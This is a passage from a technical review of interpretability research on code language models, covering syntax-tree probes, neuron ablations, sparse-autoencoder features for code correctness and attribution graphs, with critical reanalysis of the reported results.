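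Khilar argues that a cleverer attack would not solve this, because very different earlier layers can produce the same outputs. In the toy experiments, a small network with 32 internal units updated a hidden state of width 64, but the inputs varied along only 8 of the 64 dimensions. The weights for the other 56 dimensions, which make up 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in the network's first matrix (87.5%), could change without affecting any output. That percentage follows from the choice of 8 dimensions out of 64, so it should not be read as an estimate for real models, whose inputs are far more varied.

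Another of Khilar's examples does not depend on limited inputs. Two units added to a model compute the same value from the input, but one adds a vector to the hidden state and the other subtracts it, so their effects cancel for every prompt. In a code model, such a pair could register whether a loop ever ends without affecting any output. Nobody would build a model this way on purpose, but the example shows that outputs cannot rule out a computation inside the network.

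Some traces of earlier layers reach the output. The final hidden states of Khilar's toy model spread over 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only 7 or 8, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs two dimensions to contain it. This shows that the information had passed through a narrow, nonlinear stage, but it doesn't show what that stage computed.

### Vectors from an embedding service

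The theorem about models with identical outputs does not show that purchased embeddings match a code generator's hidden states. The embeddings come from a separate network, and the theorem applies only if both models assign the same next-token probabilities, which an embedding service does not return. Even two code generators with nearly identical probabilities can have very different hidden states, so a match is not guaranteed for a network trained separately for another task.

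Search tools and code generators also benefit from representing code differently. A search tool should place two functions close together if they do the same job, even if one tests `i < n` and the other `i <= n - 1`. A code generator has to distinguish them after `i <`, because the next token differs.

A researcher could try to predict a closed code model's log-odds with a linear formula, using embeddings purchased from a separate network. Success on new prompts would show that the embeddings contain information relevant to the answer. But both networks read the same code, and the code model could compute its log-odds from different features of that code.

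## Reading syntax trees from the hidden states of open code models

With an open model, a researcher can train a probe on the model's own hidden states rather than on vectors from a different model. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property of a program from hidden states while the code model's parameters stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the hidden states contain information about the property in a form the probe can use. Researchers have trained many probes to predict syntax from code models' hidden states, partly because a parser can supply the correct answer for any valid program.

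### The tree behind a line of code

The grammar of a programming language determines how the tokens of a program group together. An abstract syntax tree (AST) shows this grouping. Its leaves are tokens, and each inner node is a construct such as a loop, a function call or a comparison. In `n % 2 == 0`, the test that completes the earlier `is_even` example, Python calculates the remainder first and then compares it with 0:

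```
comparison
├── arithmetic
│   ├── n
│   ├── %
│   └── 2
├── ==
└── 0
```

The order of the tokens does not show this structure. The `2` stands between `%` and `==`, and only the grammar determines that it belongs with `%`.

Earlier probes had recovered simpler properties, such as the length of a program or the shape of its syntax tree without the labels. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the whole tree, including its labels.

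### How AST-Probe works

A probe outputs numbers, so AST-Probe needs a way to turn a tree into numbers and back. It first makes the tree binary, so that every inner node has exactly two branches, by adding filler nodes. In the example, one filler node joins `%` and `2`, and another joins `==` and `0`. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it then records the lowest node that contains both, along with that node's height above the leaves:

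| Neighbouring tokens | Lowest node containing both | Height |
|---|---|---|
| `n` and `%` | arithmetic | 2 |
| `%` and `2` | filler | 1 |
| `2` and `==` | comparison | 3 |
| `==` and `0` | filler | 1 |

These heights and labels are enough to rebuild the tree. The greatest height, 3, lies between `2` and `==`, so the first split separates `n % 2` from `== 0`. Within `n % 2`, the greatest height lies between `n` and `%`, and the splitting continues until only single tokens remain. Removing the filler nodes then restores the original tree. A separate list records single-token constructs, such as a `break` statement.

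The probe has to predict all this from the hidden states. It multiplies each token's hidden state *h*, a list of 768 numbers in these models, by a matrix *B* with 128 rows. This projects the hidden state onto a subspace of 128 dimensions. The predicted height for two neighbouring tokens is the squared distance between their projections:

predicted height = ‖B h_(i−1) − B h_i‖²

Only the order of the heights has to be right to recover the tree. Suppose a projection onto two dimensions places the five tokens at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (5, 1) and (5, 2). The squared distances between consecutive tokens are 4, 1, 9 and 1. These differ from the true heights of 2, 1, 3 and 1 but have the same order, so they give the same tree.

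The probe learns one vector for each label and predicts the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference between the two projections. For a construct of one token, it uses that token's projection instead of the difference. Training adjusts *B* and the label vectors together, and keeps the rows of *B* perpendicular and of length 1 so that *B* defines a true projection. With 128 rows, *B* has about 98,000 numbers, which is small compared with the parameter counts of the models under study.

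### Scores, baselines and layers

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 programs in each of three languages (Python, JavaScript and Go) and tested it on 4,000 more. They studied four code models: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERTa and the part of CodeT5 that reads the input. They also studied RoBERTa, which was trained on English books and Wikipedia. A predicted node counted as correct only if its label, first token and last token were correct. The table gives the F1 for the predicted nodes, with the best layer in brackets.

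| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token embeddings | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with untrained layers | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |

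The first two rows help show how much of a score comes from the code model and how much from the probe. A probe trained on 20,000 programs can learn that `def` begins a function definition. The token embeddings carry no information about the surrounding code, so their score shows how well the probe can do with this kind of knowledge alone. The untrained layers mix information between tokens randomly, which tests whether the probe can work out the tree from any mixture of tokens. Its F1 for Python is 0.37 with untrained layers and 0.75 with CodeBERT's trained ones, so the readable structure must come largely from training.

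Surprisingly little of the syntax that a probe can read from the hidden states seems to come from training on code. RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, achieves more than four-fifths of CodeBERT's gain over the untrained layers in Python, and it scores slightly higher than CodeBERTa, which was trained on code. Learning how English words and punctuation fit together may produce hidden states from which a probe can read much of a program's structure.

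In every model, the probe worked best in the middle layers. Perturbing the input could not have shown this, because models with identical outputs can have different hidden states. Moving a bracket and watching the output can show that the model responds to the bracket, but not at which layer the syntax tree becomes readable.

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. The probe did best with 64 to 128 dimensions for every model and language, or 8% to 17% of the full 768, and they concluded that the models store syntax compactly. The results show that this many dimensions are enough for the probe, but not that the other dimensions contain no syntax. Because the probe can discard a direction but not shrink it, each unnecessary dimension adds unrelated information to the distances, which alone would make larger subspaces do worse.

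### Testing whether the model uses the tree

The main objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they find. AST-Probe's baselines show that training made the syntax tree readable, but not that CodeBERT relies on the tree when it fills in a missing token.

Testing that requires an intervention, which Hernández López and colleagues did not attempt. Their method suggests one, because it divides each hidden state into two parts:

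h = (projection onto the syntax subspace) + (everything else)

A researcher could remove the 128-dimensional subspace from every token's hidden state at CodeBERT's fifth layer, run the remaining layers, and measure the log-probability of a masked closing bracket. Removing any dimensions is likely to do some damage, so the researcher would also need to test the effect of removing 128 other dimensions that account for about as much of the vectors' length, and the effect of removing the subspace on tokens that depend less on the tree, such as variable names. If the model uses the subspace for syntax, removing it should harm the prediction of brackets much more than removing the other dimensions does, and much more than it harms the prediction of variable names.

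A stricter version would replace the first part with the corresponding part from a program of the same length with a different tree. If the prediction then changed to fit the other program's tree, that would be strong evidence that the model uses this information. A negative result would be less conclusive, because later layers could recompute the structure from what remains.

### Studies that find gaps

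In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about similar models. They argued that models connect keywords and punctuation with one another, and identifiers with one another, but largely fail to connect keywords with identifiers. In `if ready:`, for example, `ready` is two steps from `if` in the tree, while in `if ready == done:` it is three steps away. They reasoned that a model cannot follow how a program chooses what to do next if its hidden states do not distinguish these cases.

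One study applied DirectProbe to 3,000 Python programs. DirectProbe groups pairs of hidden states into clusters that each have a single label, then checks how well the clusters fit new pairs, without training a classifier. One task was to tell whether a keyword and another token were two, three, four, five or six steps apart in the syntax tree. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy averaged over the five distances was 71% when the other token could be anything and 61% when it had to be an identifier. At six steps from an identifier, accuracy was 49%.

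Guessing would average 20%, so these figures show a gap but do not support the claim that the information is missing. They also give mixed support to another of the study's conclusions, that larger models encode less about code. CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, did worse than GraphCodeBERT when the other token could be anything (57%) but equally well on identifiers (61%).

GraphCodeBERT appears in both studies, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The choice of layer may explain part of it, since Anand and colleagues give their main results for the last layer, whereas AST-Probe found the most syntax at GraphCodeBERT's fourth or fifth layer. AST-Probe also searches for the directions in which syntax is easiest to read, while DirectProbe uses the full vectors, including everything unrelated to syntax. An F1 of 0.75 also allows for many errors, and Hernández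 López and colleagues did not report which nodes the probe missed. The missed nodes could include those between keywords and identifiers.

Anand and colleagues instead propose that the models encode these relations non-linearly, which makes simple probes misleading. This could explain why a linear probe misses something, but not why AST-Probe succeeds. Their evidence is also uneven. They treat more clusters than labels as a sign of non-linear encoding, but for distances between keywords and identifiers, four of the eight models in their table needed exactly five clusters for five labels.

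*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) also reports limited knowledge of syntax, but in four small models that are not transformers. Two detect duplicated code and two summarise code. The study concludes that they learn abstract patterns useful for their tasks but only part of the language's syntax, and that enlarging them helps to some extent but slows training and leads to overfitting.

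This does not contradict AST-Probe's results, because the task is harder in one respect. The probe must predict each node's position in a level-by-level numbering of the tree, rather than rank distances. Adding one statement near the top can change the number of every node below it without changing the structure there. A model may therefore score low because it represents the syntax in a way that does not preserve this numbering, although Majdinasab and colleagues treat a low score as evidence that the model cannot represent the syntax.

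### Control flow and data dependence

A syntax tree shows how code is written, but programmers also need to know how its parts affect one another when it runs. Consider these lines:

```python
total = price * count
log("calculated")
if total > 100:
    total = total - 10
```

Control flow is the order in which statements can run, so it links the first line to the second. Data dependence links the first line to the third, which uses the value of `total`. Control dependence links the third line to the fourth, which runs only if the condition holds.

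*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, for information about syntax, control flow, control dependence and data dependence. The probe combines the hidden states of each piece of code and passes them to a small neural network. Its success was measured with Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was above 0.7 in several layers for judging whether two pieces of code belonged to the same small part of a syntax tree. CodeBERT scored above 0.6 for control and data dependence. Every model did worst on control flow.

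This probe's network can learn more by itself than AST-Probe's linear projection, which makes baselines especially important. Ma and colleagues compare the layers with the token embeddings but not with an untrained model, so the scores for different relations may partly reflect how easily the probe can predict each relation from the text.

They also criticise AST-Probe for assuming that distance in a syntax tree corresponds to distance between hidden states. In one example, a variable `a` is two steps from `b` in the same condition and four steps from another `a` in a later statement, but CodeBERT's hidden states put the first `a` closer to the other `a` (66) than to `b` (85). This is a good reason not to use raw distances, but it is less of a problem for AST-Probe, which first projects the hidden states onto a subspace where distances do follow the tree.

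The large models in this study had no clear advantage over the small ones, even though they are better at writing code. Anand and colleagues found something similar with CodeRL, a version of CodeT5 further trained on whether its programs passed tests. CodeRL wrote much better code than CodeT5, but its attention weights matched the structure of programs no better. They suggest that large models rely on memorised code and that transformers may be fundamentally limited at coding. Transformers have since become far better at coding, so a simpler explanation is that the structure these methods find in a model is a poor guide to its abilities.

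### Grouping hidden states without chosen labels

Each of these probes tests for a property that the researchers chose in advance. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, grouped similar hidden states first and interpreted the groups afterwards. They fed 30,000 programs to CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and sorted the hidden states at each layer into 350 clusters. One cluster contained the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`.

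In 328 of the 350 clusters in CodeBERT's last layer, at least 90% of the tokens shared a syntactic label. Training CodeBERT further to label syntax raised this number to 341, and training it to recognise programming languages lowered it to 295. These high counts are less impressive than they look because the researchers had removed very common tokens such as `int` and `{`. Many of the remaining tokens are identifiers, and a cluster of unrelated variable names can also share a label. A comparison with clusters of token embeddings would show how much the surrounding code contributes.

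The clusters changed moderately when the researchers edited programs without changing the programs' behavior. On a scale where 0 means the clusters kept the same members, renaming identifiers gave a score of about 0.33 and reordering statements up to 0.47. The average over all edits was 0.288.

Sharma and colleagues also used clusters to explain individual predictions. Integrated gradients may pick out `<` as the most important token when a model identifies a programming language, but `<` can be a comparison, part of a Java type or the start of a block of PHP. The cluster containing its hidden state can show which of these the model treats it as.

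Three researchers with programming experience judged such explanations. They said the important token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases and the cluster helped in 48.6%. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 and 0.53). According to the paper's abstract, the improvement was 37 percentage points, and according to the main text, clusters helped in an additional 37.0% of cases where the token was not enough. The appendix can be read to mean 37.0% of only those cases, which would be about 28% of all cases.

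The study design probably favoured the clusters, because the judges saw each one with a language model's explanation that included an opinion on whether the cluster helped to explain the prediction. Their answers also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Neurons tied to one language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, did carry out an intervention, on individual neurons. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes while updating a token's vector. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and scored every neuron for each of five programming languages:

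score = average over code in the language of |activation| × |gradient of the loss|

The activation is the neuron's value, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the code. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is active and small changes to it would affect the predictions. Yin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other and was among the highest overall. These neurons made up less than 0.7% of the total in Llama and 0.5% in Qwen.

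They then set each language's neurons to zero and tested the models on programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, with these neurons set to zero and with the same number of random neurons set to zero.

| Language | Llama, intact | Without its neurons | Without random neurons | Qwen, intact | Without its neurons | Without random neurons |
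|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Java | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

In every case, the chosen neurons mattered more than random ones. This is evidence that the models use those neurons, and AST-Probe's results cannot provide the same kind of evidence about syntax. For Go in Llama, only 315 neurons made the difference, and no change to a prompt could have identified them.

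It is less clear that each group belongs to a single language. Removing Llama's Python neurons also lowered its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, whereas removing random neurons lowered it only to 37.2%. Removing Qwen's Python neurons barely changed its JavaScript score. In another random control, setting 2,290 of Llama's neurons to zero lowered its JavaScript score to 25.0%, a larger drop than removing its C++ neurons caused (to 31.1%). The experiment also does not show what the neurons contribute. They could help with syntax, the names of library functions or both, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron can have several unrelated roles.

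An earlier study, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but none for Java or C#. The difference is probably due to the study's method, which selected neurons by how they activate for different languages, without measuring their effect on predictions. When Yin and colleagues tried the same approach on Llama, removing the supposed Java neurons raised its Java score from 49.4% to 51.5%.

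### Shared layers and the disagreement over depth

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers where equivalent programs have similar hidden states. They averaged the hidden states of each program and compared the averages. Similarity was high in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen, both for functions with renamed variables and for solutions to the same problem in two languages.

High similarity alone is weak evidence, because unrelated programs might also look alike in those layers. A test on detecting duplicated functionality addresses this by requiring equivalent programs to be separated from others. Hidden states from Llama's layer 9 gave an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.68 when the researchers asked the model directly. Qwen's best layer, 38, gave an F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.77 for asking directly.

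The same layers were the worst place to read syntax. A linear probe that predicted which type of syntax node a token belonged to was most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen. This seems to contradict AST-Probe, which worked best in the middle, and other probes give further answers:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Where it is easiest to read |
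|---|---|---|
| Hernández López and colleagues | The whole tree | Middle layers |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether two pieces of code are in the same small part of the tree | Layers 2–5 |
| Ma and colleagues | A token's role in its context | Deeper layers |
| Yin and colleagues | The type of node a token belongs to | Earliest layers |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from these differences in what the probes predict. A token such as `for` or `+` largely determines its own node type, and the earliest layers still hold a nearly unchanged copy of the token. Ma and colleagues chose labels that depend on context, so a bracket in a condition has a different label from one in a function call. Accuracy on these labels rose with depth because the model needs several layers to combine the context. Rebuilding a whole tree also requires context, which fits AST-Probe's low score on token embeddings.

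The models also differ in that CodeBERT uses the code on both sides of a token, whereas Llama and Qwen use only the code before it. This difference is unlikely to be the main reason, because StarCoder and CodeLlama also process code from left to right, and context-dependent roles were still clearer in their deeper layers. Training AST-Probe on both Llama and an untrained copy of it would show whether Llama's middle layers have lost information about the tree or only about the identity of each token.

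## Sparse features for correct and incorrect code in an open model

Setting a neuron to zero, as Yin and colleagues did, can disturb several unrelated functions, because a single neuron may respond to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

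Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, for features linked to correct and incorrect programs. They then changed the model along those features' directions and checked how this affected the programs it wrote.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

The autoencoder first turns a hidden state *x* into a list of activations *a*, one for each feature:

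a = JumpReLU_θ(x W_enc + b_enc)

The learned numbers in W_enc and b_enc give each feature a raw score. JumpReLU keeps a score if it exceeds the feature's threshold θ, which is also learned, and otherwise sets it to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the features that remain:

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

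loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖a‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), b_dec is zero and λ is 0.1. For the hidden state (3, 0.2), activating both features gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.2. Activating only the first gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 0.04 and a total loss of 0.14. Training therefore favours a threshold that drops the second feature here. Real autoencoders have many more features than the hidden state has coordinates. Those in Gemma Scope, the published set that Tahimic and Cheng used, have about eight times as many. The loss measures only reconstruction error and the number of active features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

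### Choosing features for right and wrong programs

The programming problems came from MBPP, one of the two benchmarks that Kou and colleagues used. For each problem, Gemma received a description, three test cases and the comment `# Solution:`, and wrote one program at temperature 0. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Tahimic and Cheng used 50% of the problems to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% to measure the results.

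They took the hidden state of the last prompt token at each of Gemma's 26 layers. After discarding features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text, they ranked the rest in two ways. To predict whether a program would be right, they used a t-statistic, which compares a feature's average activation for right and wrong programs relative to how much the activations vary. To change Gemma's programs, they wanted features that behave like switches, so they used a separation score:

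separation = share of right programs with the feature active − share of wrong programs with the feature active

The highest score for correct programs was 0.221, for a feature in layer 16. A feature active for every problem that Gemma went on to solve, and for no others, would score 1, so this one was active only somewhat more often for the solved problems.

### A detector that nearly always answers "wrong"

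The best predictor of wrong programs, a feature in layer 19, had an F1 of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable error detection and suggest using the feature to flag programs for developers to review.

The F1 depends heavily on how often Gemma fails. Gemma solved 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were wrong. A detector that always answers "wrong" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.701, and its F1 would be 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824. The study's percentages fit a test set of 116 right and 272 wrong programs, which makes a direct comparison possible:

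| Detector | Wrong programs flagged | Right programs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in layer 19 | 268 of 272 | 113 of 116 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always "wrong" | 272 of 272 | 116 of 116 | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |

The feature flagged all but seven programs, and four of those seven were incorrect. Developers who relied on it would have to review 98% of Gemma's programs.

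The AUROC is a better summary because it does not depend on the threshold or on the share of wrong programs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. The feature's AUROC was about 0.6. With this many programs, guessing would usually give between 0.44 and 0.56, so the feature probably carries a little information about failure.

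The base rate also explains an asymmetry that Tahimic and Cheng consider one of their main findings. The best predictor of right programs had an F1 of only 0.504, and they conclude that models represent errors as anomalies but don't represent correctness. However, this predictor did better than always answering "right", which would give 0.460, while the error detector did no better than always answering "wrong". Both predictors had an AUROC of about 0.6. In the chat version of Gemma, which solved 38.4% of the problems, the error detector's F1 was 0.772, compared with 0.762 for always answering "wrong".

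Tahimic and Cheng also found that the error detector's F1 rose to 0.986 as they raised the temperature to 1.4, which they took as a sign of robustness. A detector that labels every program as incorrect would reach the same score if 97% of them were incorrect, which is plausible for a small model at such a high temperature.

The term "error detection" is misleading for another reason. The hidden state comes from the end of the prompt, before Gemma has written any code, so the feature cannot be responding to a fault in the program. It may instead respond to signs that a problem is hard. The result supports only a narrower claim, that the feature weakly predicts Gemma's failure on a problem it has just read. To find out whether the autoencoder helped, Tahimic and Cheng would need to compare the feature with a probe trained on the same hidden states, and with simple properties such as prompt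 length, which anyone can measure without access to the model.

### Steering Gemma and editing its weights

To steer a model, a researcher adds a feature's direction *d* to the hidden states while the model runs:

x′ = x + α d

The number α sets the steering strength. For the layer-16 feature, Tahimic and Cheng chose 29, the value that repaired the most programs during calibration. One task was to write code that counts how often each character occurs in a string. Without steering, Gemma wrote code that set every count to zero. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted correctly.

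Steering repaired only 4.04% of the wrong programs (11 of 272) and broke 14.66% of the right ones (17 of 116), so Gemma solved six fewer problems than without steering. Steering only when the detector predicts an error, as Tahimic and Cheng suggest, would hardly differ from constant steering, because the detector predicts an error almost every time.

The 11 repairs are also weak evidence that the feature is related to correctness. At temperature 0, an unsteered model writes the same program again and repairs nothing, so even a few repairs look statistically significant by comparison. Tahimic and Cheng therefore also used a control, a feature in layer 1 that did not distinguish right programs from wrong ones. When they edited the weights to remove this control direction, Gemma corrected 15 of the 272 programs it had previously got wrong (5.5%), a higher rate than with steering. Some of Gemma's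 failures seem so close to success that an arbitrary change to the model can fix them.

Tahimic and Cheng failed to steer Gemma towards wrong code. Their search for the best steering strength ended at 287, at which the model's output degenerated into repetitions of the digit 8.

Removing the layer-16 direction from the weights had a much larger effect. The edit changes every matrix that adds to the hidden states:

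W′ = W − W dᵀ d

Here *d* is a row vector of length 1. The product W dᵀ gives how far each row of W extends along *d*, and the subtraction removes that part. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8), the row (2, 1) extends along it by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*d*, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *d*. After the edit, these matrices cannot add anything along *d* for any prompt.

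Removing the direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs (97 of 116), while removing the control direction broke 19.0% (22 of 116). This gap is too large to plausibly be chance, so it is good evidence that Gemma needs the direction to write working programs. Outsiders could not obtain this evidence from a closed model, because prompts and fine-tuning services don't let customers choose a direction to remove.

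The direction's contribution is less clear. After the edit, Gemma often wrote only comments, or nothing, though the comments still reflected the task. The feature mainly raises the probability of formatting tokens such as spaces, tabs and comment marks, so it may help Gemma start writing code rather than write correct code. If so, removing it should turn wrong programs into comments just as often as right ones, which Tahimic and Cheng could check. Several equally prominent directions from layer 16, as in the test suggested above for AST-Probe, would be a fairer control than a single direction from layer 1.

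Tahimic and Cheng also measured attention weights, and they recommend that programmers give models test examples rather than elaborate descriptions. Steering towards right code raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards wrong code lowered it by 12.7. The 12.7-point drop comes from the intervention that made Gemma repeat the digit 8. A more direct test, which would need no internal access, would be to remove the test cases from some prompts and the descriptions from others, and compare how many problems the model solves.

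### CodeCircuit and the computation behind a line

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge each line of code from a map of the computation that produced it. It studies the chat version of Gemma-2-2b. The map is an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the next token. Building one takes four steps:

1. Replace the small network in each layer with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the small network's output from its input, using only a few active features.
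2. Add the transcoder's error back as a separate node, so that the model with replacements gives the same result as the original for this prompt.
3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at the values from this run. The remaining connections between features are linear, so each one has a definite strength.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

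The strength of the connection from feature *i* to a later feature *j* is:

w_ij = a_i × (v_j · J v_i)

Here a_i is the activation of feature *i*, v_i is the direction in which it writes, and v_j is the direction that feature *j* reads. The matrix J describes how the layers between the two features transform what feature *i* writes.

CodeCircuit then reduces each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how densely they connect, which layers they belong to and how much influence passes through the error nodes. It trains a set of decision trees to predict from this list whether the line of code is correct.

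The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, where random guessing scores 50%. It includes decision trees trained on one language and tested on another, and the best of the eight baselines for each language.

| Training data | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 79.9 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| Python | – | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| Java | 55.4 | – | 59.3 |
| C++ | 53.2 | 58.7 | – |
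| Best baseline | 51.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 |

CodeCircuit clearly beat its baselines when it was trained and tested on the same language, but it lost most of that advantage when the test language was different. He and colleagues nonetheless argue that it finds signs of error that are universal across languages. They compared the transferred decision trees only with the probability of the model's top token. On C++, the trees trained on Java barely beat the best baseline, and those trained on Python did worse than it.

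The baselines are also weak. Five use the model's output probabilities or logits, and three use its hidden states or confidence. None is a probe trained on the hidden states with the same labels, so the results do not show that the graphs reveal anything a simpler white-box method could not.

Another problem is that the labels depend on a line's position. GPT-4o judged the lines and was instructed to count every line after a violation of the task as wrong, so later lines are wrong more often. Because the prompt grows with each line, the size of a graph may reveal roughly where the line is in the program, and the decision trees could use this without detecting any error. He and colleagues found that the AUROC rose from about 80% to almost 92% as programs got longer, which they attribute to richer internal activity. But position would also become more informative in longer programs. A baseline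 that uses only the line number would help to separate these explanations.

Even if the signal is real, it is too weak for routine use. To catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines, CodeCircuit would also flag 78% of the correct ones.

He and colleagues intervened on Gemma to test whether the graphs identify causes. In a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, Gemma had written `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, an error that can make the program run forever. They traced this line to a feature in the middle layers that they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they set the feature to zero and ran Gemma again, it wrote the correct line.

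The example shows that the feature influenced this choice, but not that the interpretation is right or that the method works in general. He and colleagues mention other successful corrections but give no success rate or count of correct programs that the same edits would break. They also do not show what happens when they switch off other features in the same layers. If Gemma assigned nearly equal probability to the two versions of the line, many small changes could have switched its output from one to the other. Tahimic and Cheng's results for the control direction make this a serious possibility.

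### Disputes over sparse features

Both studies treat features as parts of Gemma, but features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. Researchers measure this by training two autoencoders on the same hidden states and comparing their feature directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a test from earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, in which two features match if the cosine between their directions is above 0.7. The paper proposes penalising large weights during training to make features more stable.

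Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that, across many models and autoencoders, the features most likely to reappear between runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild hidden states and predict the next token. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but groups of them could still cover the same subspace in each run.

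In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might find the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another might find (1, 2, 2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3 and (2, −2, 1)/3. No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so none match, yet both sets describe the whole space equally well. A researcher who named the directions in each set would get two different lists of concepts.

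Tahimic and Cheng found that removing the layer-16 feature had a large effect, so by Gerasimov and colleagues' account it is more likely than most features to reappear in a second autoencoder trained on the same layer. Only training that second autoencoder could confirm this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good performance does not guarantee reproducible features.

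Another criticism is that much simpler autoencoders do almost as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested some that kept random values in either the encoder or the decoder throughout training. At predicting a property of the text from five features, these came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points sometimes rebuilt hidden states better than a fully trained autoencoder.

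This result may partly reflect unreliable tests. *Sanity Checks* took some of its measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of SAEBench's measures should not be used and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. If a test can hardly distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones, a near-tie with a partly random one is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders, but reported improvements in them also deserve less trust.

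Practical comparisons raise further doubts about steering with autoencoder features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, describe a benchmark that tested whether steering could make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average hidden states scored 84.5, while a version based on autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two methods worked at different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap. Tahimic and Cheng could make the same comparison by subtracting Gemma's average hidden state for incorrect programs from its average for correct ones and steering along the result.

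Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that a successful edit may not reveal how a model normally works. They describe a case in which an edit changed the answer through a previously inactive pathway. This concern applies more to steering than to removing a direction, because steering can push hidden states to values they would not otherwise reach.

For a known target, such as predicting whether a program will pass its tests, they recommend starting with an ordinary probe. For controlling output, they recommend also trying a direction taken straight from the hidden states. They consider sparse autoencoders more useful when researchers do not know in advance what to look for, or want to study many questions about the same model with one set of features.

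### Tools and hardware in 2026

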